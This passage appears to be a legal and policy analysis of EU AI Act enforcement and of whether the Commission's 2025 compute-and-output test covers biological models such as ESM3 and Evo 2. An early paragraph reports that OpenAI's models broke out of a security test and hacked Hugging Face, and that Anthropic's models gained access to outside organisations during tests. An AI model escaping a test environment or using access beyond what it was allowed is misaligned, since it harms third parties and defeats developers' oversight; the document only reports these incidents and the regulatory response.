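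The Commission can also have a provider withdraw or recall a model, though not the copies of open weights that people have already downloaded.

The European Commission has said it prefers to hold technical talks with providers and keep its formal powers in reserve. Its resources are modest. Its evaluation unit had 36 people just before the powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The Scientific Panel adds 60 outside experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

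The AI Office almost certainly sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, the date given in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers of these models. A commentary on the legal site Mondaq gives 29 August, but Borak (2026) had already reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, which The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) places on the weekend of 29 and 30 August.

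The requests came in two sets, according to Mondaq. One set went to developers of advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published training summaries nor taken part in informal talks, and covered copyright and training data.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a security test and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reported that its models had gained access to three outside organisations during tests. On 6 November the AI Office sent both companies further questions, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. It asked how many incidents there had been, which had occurred in Europe, which models were involved and what the companies had changed. Virkkunen said that all the companies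 had answered the first requests and that her staff were analysing the replies.

Some newspapers had called this an investigation as early as October, but Virkkunen described an investigation as something that could still follow, in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), published on 24 November, still gives the follow-up questions as the Commission's latest step. It also covers an open letter in which campaigners urge EU leaders to move on to evaluations, removal from the market and fines.

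The companies may have a defence under the research exclusions. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers think these exclusions put testing beyond the Act's reach. A Commission official gave a different answer in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, saying that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official has a fair point, since the exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover tests in real-world conditions. But OpenAI did not set out to run such a test, and the exclusion does not address accidents, so a court may have to decide.

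Biology has hardly come up. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* quotes Virkkunen as saying that the risks at present lie mainly in cybersecurity, though she warned that highly capable models could one day help people develop biological weapons. The Commission has not published the full list of companies it wrote to, so outsiders cannot tell whether any developer of biological models was among them.

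## The Commission's 2025 test: training compute and type of output

In July 2025, two weeks before the duties on general-purpose models began to apply, the European Commission gave developers a quicker way to judge whether a model is general-purpose than counting its distinct tasks. Under its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer checks its own records for how much computation it used in training and what kind of output the model produces.

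The test does not bind providers, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. It still matters in practice because the Commission alone enforces these rules and has said it will base its enforcement on its own interpretation.

### Why the Commission did not list tasks

The Commission did not adopt Nicolas Moës's proposal for an official list of tasks because it concluded that models have too many abilities and uses for a precise list to be feasible. It also wanted conditions that are simple to check, since many developers have to work out whether the rules apply to them.

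The Commission also considered benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare models. In its April 2025 consultation draft, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, it called them "too immature" for reliable classification, although it said they might help in individual cases. In the final text, it left open whether it would use them in future.

The Commission settled on training compute partly because recital 98 specifies a number of parameters but not how much data counts as a "large amount of data". Training compute grows with both, so a single threshold can stand in for them. The Commission admits that compute is an imperfect proxy for generality and has promised to keep looking for alternatives that small developers could easily use.

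### The criterion

A model counts as general-purpose, as a first indication, if it meets both of these conditions:

- its training compute is greater than 10²³ FLOP;
- it can generate language (as text or audio), or images from text, or video from text.

The Commission counts computer code as text and speech as audio. Large chatbots and large text-to-image generators meet both conditions.

Recital 98 provides a fairly clear basis for the compute condition but not for the output condition, because it does not mention the kind of data a model handles. The Commission took the output condition from the examples of generated content in recital 99. The Guidelines turned these examples into a requirement and narrowed them slightly, so that audio has to include language, and images or video have to be generated from text.

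Under the criterion, a model without any of these outputs is probably not general-purpose, whether its developer used 10²² or 10²⁶ FLOP to train it. Such a model can count as general-purpose only through an exception.

### Working out the compute

For some large language models built on the transformer, the usual neural-network design for chatbots, the Commission suggests this approximation:

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

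Here *C* is the training compute in FLOP, *P* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Making a prediction for each token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of about six.

If a developer trains a model with one billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens, the formula gives 6 × 10⁹ × 3 × 10¹², or 1.8 × 10²² FLOP, which is less than a fifth of the 10²³ threshold. The developer would need almost 17 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

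This test is stricter than the wording of recital 98 suggests. A billion-parameter model trained on three trillion tokens, equivalent to very roughly 28 million books, would fall below the compute threshold, even though most people would call that a large amount of data.

The formula suits "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token. Developers of other models, or those who kept no count of tokens, can start from the hardware:

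*C* = *N* × *L* × *H* × *U*

They multiply the number of processors (*N*) by the training time in seconds (*L*), the peak speed of each processor (*H*) and the average share of that speed in use (*U*). Suppose a start-up rents 200 processors with a peak of 300 trillion operations a second, the figure the Commission uses for one common type, and runs them at 50% for 30 days. Training then uses about 7.8 × 10²² FLOP, which is below the 10²³ threshold, but another nine days would take the model over it.

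Developers can estimate training compute by any method, as long as they believe the estimate is accurate to within 30% and write down their assumptions. For the start-up, a 30% error would be just enough to reach the threshold.

To justify the figure of 10²³, the Commission examined eight widely used models with very roughly a billion parameters each, without naming them. They are listed here in order of compute, labelled with the Commission's letters.

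| Model | Type | Parameters | Basis of the estimate | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Language | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion tokens | 7.5 × 10²² |
| B | Image | 1 billion | 200,000 processor hours | about 10²³ |
| C | Language | 600 million | 36 trillion tokens | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| G | Language | 2.6 billion | about 10 trillion tokens | 1.5 × 10²³ |
| D | Language | 1.5 billion | 18 trillion tokens | 1.6 × 10²³ |
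| F | Language | 2.5 billion | 12 trillion tokens | 1.8 × 10²³ |
| E | Language | 1.7 billion | 36 trillion tokens | 3.7 × 10²³ |
| H | Language | 1 billion | 370,000 processor hours | 6.5 × 10²³ |

Model A has the most parameters of the eight and the lowest compute, while model C is above the threshold with well under a billion parameters. Model G's developer trained it on only 61 billion tokens but went through them 164 times, and the formula counts every pass as if the data were new. Compute is therefore a better measure of how much training a model received than of how much distinct data it was trained on. A developer with a small, specialised dataset can reach a high compute figure by repeating the data, without making the model any broader.

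Model H's figure looks too high. If its developer had used 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP on a billion parameters, the first formula would imply more than 100 trillion training tokens, three times as many as for any other model on the list. More likely, the processors ran below the 50% utilization the Commission assumed. The Commission estimated one model in the April draft both ways and got similar results, but the two methods can evidently disagree.

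Only operations that contribute directly to updating the model's parameters count towards the 10²³ threshold. This excludes failed experiments, safety tests, and the training of a larger model whose outputs the developer used as training data, although a small model can gain considerable ability from such data.

### What changed between April and July

The April draft set the threshold at 10²² FLOP, a tenth of the final figure. The billion-parameter model trained on 3 trillion tokens would have exceeded it. The law firm Freshfields noted that, after the change, fewer models would be presumed to qualify than people had expected.

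The draft had four reference models, three of them below 10²³ FLOP of training compute. The final list keeps one of those three, as model A, and leaves out the two smallest, at 2 × 10²² and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. The Commission's explanation is a footnote that sets aside small models from academic groups and research non-profits.

This is a weak reason for moving a threshold that is supposed to track generality, because a model's abilities do not depend on whether a university or a company trained it. The Act also has other ways to spare academic developers, through its commercial-activity condition and its exclusion for models made solely for research. Raising the threshold spared commercial developers of small language models too. The Commission did not make the better argument that models trained with 10²² FLOP are not very competent at most tasks.

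The list of outputs also changed. In April the test covered models that could generate "text and/or images". A model trained only on speech was outside the presumption, but the Commission gave an example of one that should still count because benchmarks showed it could do about as much as a text model. In July the Commission added speech and text-to-video to the list and narrowed the requirement for images.

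Under the draft, the developer of a model trained only on computer code could rebut the presumption, because the model was competent at only "a narrow set of tasks (coding)". That was hard to defend, since people write code to run payrolls, steer aircraft and analyse crop yields. The final text drops the example and counts code as text in a footnote, so a code-only model above 10²³ FLOP now meets the criterion. Its provider may still argue that coding is narrow, but can no longer cite the Commission's example.

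The final text also has a looser legal form than the draft. The draft presumed that text or image models above the threshold were general-purpose and that those below it were not, and evidence could rebut either presumption. The final text has an indicative criterion with exceptions, but no rule on who has to prove them.

### The models held out of scope

The Commission illustrates the criterion with one example of a model that is in scope and nine examples of models that are out of scope. The model in scope is a language model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP on a broad range of text from the internet. One of the models out of scope is a text model that was trained with only 10²² FLOP and cannot do a wide range of tasks. The other eight were all trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the threshold.

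The Commission says that six of these meet the criterion, but it excludes them because they can perform only a narrow range of tasks. They transcribe speech, read text aloud, sharpen images, fill in missing parts of images, generate songs, or generate sound effects. The other two don't produce the type of output the criterion requires. One plays chess or video games, and the other is for "modelling weather patterns or physical systems". The Commission treats their narrow range of tasks as confirmation that they are not general-purpose.

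All eight explanations rely on the same condition, that a model is not general-purpose if it can only competently perform a narrow set of tasks. The Commission never shows that the tasks are narrow. It gives each set of tasks a single name, such as transcribing speech, which makes the set look like one task.

For transcription this seems right, because few people would say that writing down a lecture and writing down a phone call are different skills. It is less clear for video games, because "playing video games" covers quite different tasks, such as racing, strategy games and word puzzles.

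"Physical systems" is the broadest label. It covers air flowing over a wing, heat spreading through a reactor and stress in a bridge, which engineers in different industries study for different reasons. A single model that handled all three well could reasonably be said to perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Commission might answer that such a model still only simulates physics, but that answer again relies on the cross-field reading of the Act, which the Commission assumes in its example without arguing for it.

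The Commission does not always apply its own criterion consistently either. It writes that a model for sharpening images meets the criterion because it can generate images, but the final criterion requires generating images from text, and such a model starts from another image. This explanation is probably left over from the April draft, under which any image output was enough. The outcome is the same either way, because the judgement about narrow tasks decides the case.

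None of the Commission's examples comes from biology or chemistry. The closest are models of weather and physical systems, so the developer of a biological or chemical model has to reason by analogy. This is easy for a model that does one task but gets harder as the number of tasks grows, because the Commission doesn't say when a set of tasks stops being narrow.

### An exception in both directions

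The criterion is "not an absolute rule", according to the European Commission's questions and answers on the Guidelines. A model that meets it is not general-purpose if it "exceptionally" lacks significant generality or cannot competently do a wide range of distinct tasks. A model that does not meet it is still general-purpose if, exceptionally, it has significant generality and can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks.

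The Commission has not ruled out treating scientific models as general-purpose. One that generates only molecules could still count if it passed the Act's own test. But this part of the exception has had little attention. All the Commission's worked exceptions are models that meet the main criterion but are not general-purpose. Since speech was added to that criterion, no example shows a model that fails it but is still general-purpose.

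Under the April draft, models that could not generate text or images might still qualify if their generality and capabilities were comparable to those of models that could. This standard would have been hard for a scientific model to meet, because a text model can handle almost any subject. The final text gives less guidance, since it drops the comparison and leaves only the words of the Act.

The word "exceptionally" does not appear in the Act's definition, so it probably describes how often the Commission expects such cases, and a court would have no reason to treat it as an additional requirement. The Act covers any model that displays significant generality and competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks, however unusual that is among models of its type. The word could still discourage a regulator from using the exception at all.

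The exception also means that a model that does not meet the criterion may still carry duties, because the Commission assesses models case by case. A company with a scientific model at 10²⁴ FLOP could reasonably assume that it had no duties, and the Commission could later disagree. The risk is small for now, but a careful lawyer would still want a written explanation of why the model's tasks are narrow.

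### Is language the only source of breadth?

The Commission chose these outputs because models trained to generate language can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. It argues that no other modality "confers such a wide range of capabilities".

This claim holds for language models, because text can be about anything. Users can also instruct a language model in ordinary words, and can ask for tasks that its developer never considered. A model that learns only from weather maps has no comparable flexibility.

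But the Act's definition depends on whether a particular model can do a wide range of distinct tasks, not on which modality gives the widest range of abilities. A model could do a wide range of tasks while being far less versatile than a chatbot. The Commission accepts this for image and video models, which it says typically have fewer capabilities and uses than language models but may still qualify because they can produce a wide range of visual outputs.

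That concession is difficult to reconcile with the excluded examples. An image generator can draw a company logo, an illustration for a children's book and a plan for a garden. These are different tasks because their subjects and uses differ, although the model always turns text into a picture. If variety of content is enough to make these different tasks, one could say that a model of physical systems also does different tasks when it simulates a wing and a bridge.

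Defenders of the distinction can cite recital 99, which mentions images and video, and the fact that people in most occupations have some use for pictures. These are reasonable grounds for including image generators, but they are little help in judging whether a scientific model does many distinct tasks.

The transcription example shows another problem, which is that a model can generate language and have hardly any breadth. A chatbot is broad because its developer trained it on text about a very wide range of subjects, and the Commission relies on this when it explains why its in-scope model qualifies. Language output is mostly a convenient sign of broad training data. Parliament wanted to include broad data in the definition in 2023, but the negotiators left it out, and the Commission has brought back something close to it in the Guidelines.

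A few months before the Guidelines, the Commission took a more open view. It said in *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers, that models could achieve significant generality within a single modality "if the modality is flexible enough". Models that developers had made particularly good at several tasks "in a specific domain" could also achieve it. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the previous December's version, had mentioned only models that were good at a specific task.

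The sentence about domains is ambiguous. It may mean only that a chatbot remains general after its developer has tuned it for medicine, which nobody disputes. On a broader reading, it would include a model built for one science from the start. The Commission did not repeat either sentence when it explained the definition in the Guidelines, and it did not say whether its view had changed.

On balance, the reasoning supports a presumption that large language models are general-purpose. The Commission's evidence does not justify any presumption about models with other outputs, including a presumption that they are narrow.

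### The case for a simple test

The criterion's advantages are greatest for small developers. Some start-ups could not tell whether the Council's 2022 definition covered them. A company of ten people can work out its training compute in an afternoon from an invoice for rented processors, whereas testing a model on hundreds of tasks and paying a lawyer to say which of them are distinct could take months.

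A compute threshold also leaves little room for dispute. Models with the same training compute and type of output are classified the same way, whichever official reviews them, and a company gains nothing by describing its model as less capable than it is. The European Commission's summary page, *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, promises "straightforward technical criteria" that let developers innovate with confidence.

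The criterion still leaves some uncertainty. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, a report on further questions and answers from the AI Office, notes companies' complaints that the technical distinctions are still hard to apply. Most of the difficulty probably arises in unusual cases, since any developer of a large chatbot knows that its model is covered.

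How precise a test needs to be depends on the consequences of its result. For most general-purpose models, the consequence is that the provider must produce documents. If the Commission's test misses a text model trained with 5 × 10²² FLOP, a few firms go without technical information and the public goes without a summary of the training data. That loss is acceptable because the test spares thousands of small developers a difficult legal analysis.

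However, the same test also determines which models can be subject to the duties on systemic risk, so a mistake could leave a dangerous model without any required safety evaluation. A rough proxy that is good enough for paperwork is much less suitable for this second use, and the Commission made no separate allowance for that use.

### The text since July 2025

The July text was formally a draft. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), the Commission would adopt it once it had been translated into every EU language. The Commission's page now offers all 24 language versions. In May 2026 it still carried the date of 18 July 2025 and listed no revised edition.

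Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update of 30 July 2026, dates guidelines on general-purpose AI to 18 July 2026 in one place and to 28 April 2026 in another. Both dates look like mistakes. The first is the publication date of the existing Guidelines with the wrong year, and the Commission's page showed no new edition after April. The update gives the same threshold as the existing Guidelines, 10²³ FLOP, but its summary of the outputs as "language/images/audio" is too broad, since instrumental music is audio and would not meet the condition.

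The Commission can change the criterion without going back to Parliament and the Council. It has committed to reviewing the Guidelines when experience, technology, enforcement or a court ruling makes that necessary, and it may amend or withdraw them. The law firm Orrick, which compared the draft and final texts in *EU Commission* (2025), expects them to evolve. The Commission has also invited researchers, civil society groups and its Scientific Panel to contribute to future consultations, where a biologist who thinks the list of outputs is too short could argue for a longer one.

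## ESM3, a protein model, put to the European test

Two published analyses apply the Act's definition and the Commission's criterion to the ESM3 family of protein models. They reach different conclusions about whether a protein sequence counts as "language", and one gives the wrong training compute for the version that anyone can download.

### What ESM3 does and who provides it

Hayes, Rao and colleagues introduced ESM3 in *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (2024). They converted each protein's sequence, shape and function keywords into tokens, with each shape becoming a string of symbols from a set of about 4,000. They then hid a random part of each protein's tokens, sometimes a few and sometimes nearly all, and trained the model to restore them. Because the amount hidden varied, the model accepts almost any mixture of sequence, shape and keywords.

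ESM3's best-known product is a protein that glows green. The researchers gave ESM3 a few amino acids from the core of a natural fluorescent protein and made 96 of the proposed designs in the laboratory. One of them glowed faintly and was unlike any known protein. They had the model continue from that design, made 96 more and found one about as bright as the natural proteins. According to Biohub's *ESM3*, a web page about the model, the brighter protein matches its nearest known relative at only 58% of positions.

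The start-up EvolutionaryScale launched all three sizes of ESM3 in June 2024. In a January 2025 update published in *ESM3*, the company invited scientists in universities and industry to try some of the models through an API. Biohub, a non-profit research organisation founded by Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg, now presents ESM3 on its website as the work of "our team". It offers a hosted API, downloadable weights for the smallest size and a version on Amazon's cloud.

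Biohub is therefore the organisation most likely to have any duties today, although none of the Guidelines' examples covers a model that passes from one organisation to another. ESM3 was on the market before August 2025, so its provider would have until 2 August 2027 to comply. A new version from a fresh training run would not get that extra time.

The exclusion for models made solely for scientific research probably does not cover the largest version, ESM3-large. EvolutionaryScale announced at the launch that it was working with Amazon and the chipmaker NVIDIA to speed up applications such as drug discovery. *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law* (Hopkins, 2025) also concludes that ESM3-large falls outside the research exclusions.

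### Integration, generality and distinct tasks

Qureshi and colleagues regard the condition about downstream integration as clearly met, and earlier uses of the ESM models support their view. *A survey of downstream applications of evolutionary scale modeling protein language models* reviews what researchers have built on the family. Biohub lists projects that used earlier ESM models to flag worrying coronavirus variants, predict which mutations cause disease and work out what an enzyme does. These projects serve public health, medical genetics and biochemistry, so the applications vary widely unless a regulator counts all protein work as a single application.

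Generality is harder to establish, although all three sizes of ESM3 have more than the billion parameters mentioned in recital 98, and the model was trained by self-supervision, restoring hidden parts of proteins.

The recital also requires a large amount of data. The 98-billion-parameter version of ESM3 learned from 771 billion distinct tokens, which describe 2.78 billion natural proteins along with synthetic additions. The developers trained the open version on about 300 billion tokens. Most of the language models on the Commission's reference list learned from trillions of tokens, but one learned from only 61 billion distinct tokens, which its developer repeated many times. A provider of ESM3 could therefore hardly argue that its dataset was too small. It would do better to argue that the model is narrow.

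Whether ESM3 is narrow depends on its tasks. The results below come from Hayes and colleagues and concern the open version.

| Task | What the user supplies | What the model returns | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure prediction | A sequence | A three-dimensional shape | Accuracy of 0.83 out of 1, against 0.86 for ESMFold, a specialised predictor |
| Function prediction | A sequence | Keywords | Average precision of 0.81 out of 1 |
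| Estimating the effect of a mutation | A sequence with one amino acid changed | A score for the change | Correlation of 0.45 with laboratory measurements, for proteins not from viruses |

ESM3 can also propose a sequence for a given shape, and it can design a new protein from a few fragments and keywords. The developers mostly checked these designs by using a second program to predict whether the proteins would fold as requested.

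The open version predicts structures almost as well as a specialist model and is fairly good at assigning functions. Its correlation of 0.45 on the effects of mutations is moderate, so a regulator might not accept that it estimates them "competently". The largest version does better where the developers report a comparison, scoring 0.895 for structure prediction, slightly above the specialist's 0.865 in the same test.

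Qureshi and colleagues list five tasks for ESM3, from structure prediction to step-by-step protein design, and think it unclear whether these amount to a wide range of distinct tasks. If the tasks can all come from one field, there is a reasonable case that they do, but if they must span several fields, even a longer list of protein tasks would not be enough.

The training method partly supports the claim that ESM3 is general, since the developers mostly trained it to fill in whatever parts they had hidden. But they also had it practise particular tasks. In 5% of the training examples with a known shape, they arranged the hidden parts so that the model practised placing amino acids that lie close together in the folded protein but far apart along the chain. A developer can therefore steer a training run towards chosen uses even when its form is general.

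### Which version exceeds the compute threshold

Qureshi and colleagues write that training even the smallest ESM3 variant took about ten times the Commission's threshold of 10²³ FLOP. They report that this variant has 1.4 billion parameters and was trained on 771 billion tokens, using 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

These numbers do not fit together. By the Commission's formula, one pass of a 1.4-billion-parameter model over 771 billion tokens takes:

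6 × (1.4 × 10⁹) × (771 × 10⁹) ≈ 6.5 × 10²¹ FLOP

To use 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the developers would have had to repeat the whole dataset about 165 times. Hayes and colleagues give that figure for ESM3 "at its largest scale", the version with 98 billion parameters. Their table of training runs, which has slightly more exact parameter counts, agrees closely with the formula.

| Version | Parameters | Tokens seen in training | Compute by the formula (FLOP) | Compute reported (FLOP) | Compared with 10²³ |
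|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, long run | 1.4 billion | 320 billion | 2.7 × 10²¹ | 2.7 × 10²¹ | Under 3% of it |
| Medium | 7.7 billion | 550 billion | 2.5 × 10²² | 2.5 × 10²² | About a quarter of it |
| Large | 98.5 billion | 1.8 trillion | 1.06 × 10²⁴ | 1.07 × 10²⁴ | Almost 11 times it |

The table does not name the open version, but Hayes and colleagues say elsewhere that they trained it on 300 billion tokens, which matches the long run of the small model. An earlier small model was trained on only about 80 billion. The open version's training compute is therefore about 37 times below the threshold, too far for the 30% error that the Commission tolerates in an estimate to matter. It would also have been below the lower threshold of 10²² FLOP in the April 2025 draft, which the medium version would have exceeded.

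The three sizes of ESM3 came from separate training runs, so they are separate models under the European test, and the compute of the largest does not count for the other two. The European Commission takes a broad view of what counts as one model, but it starts from a single large training run and adds whatever the provider then does to the resulting model.

The correction matters because Qureshi and colleagues chose to analyze the open version, which a malicious person could most easily copy and run. Their conclusion that the Guidelines leave it out still holds, and is stronger than they argue, because the open version fails the compute condition as well as the language condition. But with the corrected figure, dropping the language condition would bring in only the largest version, which people can use only through an API with a safety filter. Hopkins avoids the problem by applying the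 test to ESM3-large and using the right figure.

### Whether a protein sequence is "language"

For the largest version, the result under the criterion depends on whether its output counts as language.

Hopkins points out that the Commission did not specify "human language". ESM3 takes in and generates strings of amino acids, whose order carries meaning much as word order does in a sentence. The Commission does mention "natural language" in describing an in-scope model, but she treats this as one example, with others possible. She suggests that the AI Office need only clarify that biological languages qualify.

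Scientists' vocabulary supports her argument. Hayes and colleagues call ESM3 a generative language model, and *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures*, a review of protein-design software, describes it as a large language model that has learned the "grammar" of proteins. She could also have cited the Commission's footnote that counts computer code as text, because it shows that "language" already covers more than the languages people speak.

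Qureshi and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion. They infer that the Commission meant human language, because it refers to speech. They add that the abilities the Commission associates with language (communicating, storing knowledge and reasoning) depend on people being able to understand the result.

They also claim that ESM3 receives no human language at any stage, which is not quite right. The full vocabulary of function keywords contains about 68,000 English terms, which the model can both accept and return. Hopkins's argument still fails, because users can choose terms from a fixed list but cannot write the model a sentence. A program that labels a photograph "cat" also outputs an English word without generating language in any useful sense.

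Paragraph 19 of the Guidelines supports Qureshi and colleagues. There the Commission justifies choosing language by the wide range of abilities that language gives a model. If "language" included protein sequences, the Commission would be claiming that a protein model typically has a wider range of abilities than a model that generates pictures of any subject, which would be hard to defend.

Hopkins argues that ESM3 has all the abilities that the Commission mentions, because it communicates in protein language, stores biological knowledge and reasons across sequence, structure and function. The claim about knowledge is fair, since the model could not predict a protein's function without it. "Reasoning" is a looser description, because here it means combining several partial descriptions to fill a gap. The claim about communication is the weakest, because people cannot understand a new protein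 sequence by reading it, so the developers check designs with other software and in the laboratory.

Her interpretation is also hard to limit. ESM3's developers turned three-dimensional shapes into strings of tokens, and other developers can do the same with weather maps or chess moves. If any string of symbols with regular patterns counted as language, chess and weather models could also meet the output condition, but the Commission gives both as examples of models that do not.

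Qureshi and colleagues therefore have the better reading of the current Guidelines. The AI Office could still adopt Hopkins's meaning, because the Commission may revise the text, but this would be a change of policy and would need a new explanation to replace paragraph 19.

### The exception for models that fail the criterion

Hopkins also argues that generality within biology should satisfy the exception in paragraph 20 of the Guidelines. This argument does not depend on the meaning of "language".

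Her best evidence is that the Commission accepts image generators as general-purpose AI because their pictures vary widely. ESM3's outputs are similarly varied in use. Biohub describes prompting ESM3 for part of an enzyme that breaks down plastic, and hopes to develop special versions for drug design. An enzyme for a recycling plant, a medicine and a glowing marker for the laboratory are all proteins, but they serve different industries. A regulator could reply that few people outside the life sciences want to generate proteins.

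Hopkins also argues that biological models combine well, because one model's output can become another's input. The review that calls ESM3 a large language model confirms that researchers can feed ESM3's results into other models of protein structure. But this is evidence for integration, which the Act treats as a separate condition from generality. A weather model's forecasts feed into software for airlines and power companies, and that doesn't make the model more general. What tools can do together is also poor evidence of what each is "capable of" doing.

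Qureshi and colleagues agree that ESM3 is general within its field and needs little retraining for new protein tasks. They doubt that this will qualify it as general-purpose AI, because the Guidelines list a model of "physical systems" among those out of scope, and they think ESM3 closely matches that description. The comparison is weaker than they suggest, because the Commission's example is a model trained specifically for modelling physical systems, and it is excluded on the condition that it can do only a narrow set of tasks. Whether ESM3's tasks are narrow is in dispute.

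The exception has no minimum compute, so it could in principle cover the open version too. Qureshi and colleagues note that the core functions are the same in every size of the model. But Hayes and colleagues found that larger versions were better at the hardest design problems, so there is a weaker case that the small open version is competent.

The wording of the Act would allow a regulator to apply the exception to the largest version of ESM3, but the regulator would have to accept that a model can be general within one field, and the Commission's own examples imply the opposite. Hopkins also warns that deciding model by model could produce uneven results and leave models unregulated if nobody refers them to the AI Office.

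### Designating ESM3 as a systemic risk

Qureshi and colleagues argue that the Commission could read the definition broadly enough to treat ESM3 as general-purpose, and then designate it as posing systemic risk. They rely on Annex XIII, which refers to biological sequences, and on recital 110, which mentions models that lower the barriers to developing weapons, including biological ones.

Both passages apply only to general-purpose models. To show high-impact capability, Qureshi and colleagues rely mainly on the ways ESM3 might make a biological attack easier, but this evidence cannot help show that ESM3 is a general-purpose model.

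Even if ESM3 qualified as general-purpose, its largest version used only about a ninth of the 10²⁵ FLOP at which the Act presumes high-impact capabilities. The Commission would therefore have to show that its capabilities or impact were equivalent to those of "the most advanced models", and it expects that standard to rise as models improve.

If "the most advanced models" are the leading general-purpose ones, ESM3 has almost no chance of matching them. It cannot summarise a document or write software, and most tests that developers use to rank chatbots do not apply to it. The Commission could instead compare it with other biological models, as Annex XIII seems to allow. Qureshi and colleagues do this, citing a published description of ESM3 as a "frontier" model. ESM3's own developers wrote that description in 2024, so the Commission would need current test results. It would also have to explain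 why leading in protein design is equivalent to having the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models.

A provider must meet the heavier duties from the moment the Commission informs it of a designation. It can ask the Commission to reconsider after six months at the earliest, and only for new reasons. Designation might change little about access to the largest version of ESM3, because users already reach it through an API with a filter. The open version would need its own decision, which would come too late to restrict copies already downloaded.

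### The open version's licence

If the Commission treated the open version as general-purpose but without systemic risk, its provider's duties would depend on the licence. At the launch, EvolutionaryScale made the code and weights available "for non-commercial use". That restriction rules out the open-source exemption, even though the weights are public, Hayes and colleagues describe the architecture in detail, and they removed data on viruses and certain toxins before training as a precaution.

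Qureshi and colleagues describe non-commercial licences for some models in the ESM family and more permissive ones for others. A permissive licence for one version would not reduce the provider's duties for another, since each is a separate model. Under the launch terms, the provider of the open version would have the same duties as the provider of a closed model.

If Biohub allowed commercial use and met the other conditions, it would only have to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Hayes and colleagues already list the databases they used and the number of tokens from each, which covers much of the summary.

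Keeping the non-commercial restriction would instead support a claim to the research exclusion, since Hayes and colleagues wrote that they were releasing the open version to the academic research community. But EvolutionaryScale would have had trouble showing that research was the sole purpose, because it was also offering larger versions to industry and the free one could attract customers. Biohub might find this easier to show because it is a non-profit.

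## Evo 2 and NatureLM: a model that writes only DNA and one that also writes text

The largest version of ESM3 passes the compute condition of the Commission's test but fails the output condition, because it generates proteins, which are not language in the Commission's sense. The output condition also matters for two other open-weight models, Evo 2 and NatureLM. The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, released Evo 2 in February 2025 with the chipmaker NVIDIA and several universities. Evo 2 reads and writes only DNA. NatureLM, which Microsoft described the same month, works with DNA, proteins, small molecules and materials, and users give it instructions in English.

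### Evo 2's training compute

DNA is a chain of four chemical letters, and each letter pairs with a partner on the opposite strand, so biologists measure its length in base pairs. According to *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet*, the larger version of Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and learned from 9.3 trillion base pairs in more than 128,000 genomes. The peer-reviewed paper in *Nature*, *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), rounds this to 9 trillion. If each base pair counts as one token, the Commission's formula gives:

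6 × (40 × 10⁹) × (9.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This estimate is about 22 times the 10²³ threshold and twice the figure for the largest ESM3. It is approximate because the Commission meant the formula for transformers, and Evo 2 combines transformer-style layers with a second design. But Evo 2 would fall below the threshold only if the estimate were more than 20 times too high.

Evo 2 also comes in a 7-billion-parameter version, which reaches 10²³ FLOP after training on about 2.4 trillion base pairs, roughly a quarter of the full dataset.

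*Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet* overstates Evo 2's computational scale by saying it matches that of leading text models. Evo 2 was trained with 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a quarter of the 10²⁵ above which the AI Act presumes that a model is among the most advanced. Even if Evo 2 counted as general-purpose, its provider would not owe the duties on systemic risk unless the Commission designated the model as posing such risk.

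### How general a genome model is

Evo 2 fails the output condition because it generates only DNA. Hopkins argues that biological sequences are a kind of language, naming Evo 2 and ESM3, and notes that NVIDIA described Evo 2 as using the "language of life". That slogan is weak evidence of what the Commission meant by language, and the objections to treating protein sequences as language apply equally to DNA.

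Her argument is more promising under the exception for models that fail the criterion but are still general. Evo 2 covers more of biology than ESM3. About 2% of human DNA codes for proteins, and a protein model does not cover most of the rest, including the stretches that control when genes switch on. Evo 2 was trained on whole genomes of bacteria, plants and animals, including humans.

Arc Institute's *Evo 2* (2026), a review of the model's first year, describes how other researchers used it. One team scored variants of a gene linked to Alzheimer's disease and found that the scores reflected how much each variant may add to a person's risk. Another used it to classify genetic variants in farm animals. The model scored 0.921 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, and 0.844 on a harder test that compared only variants of the same type. A third team adapted it to study how DNA folds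 inside the cell.

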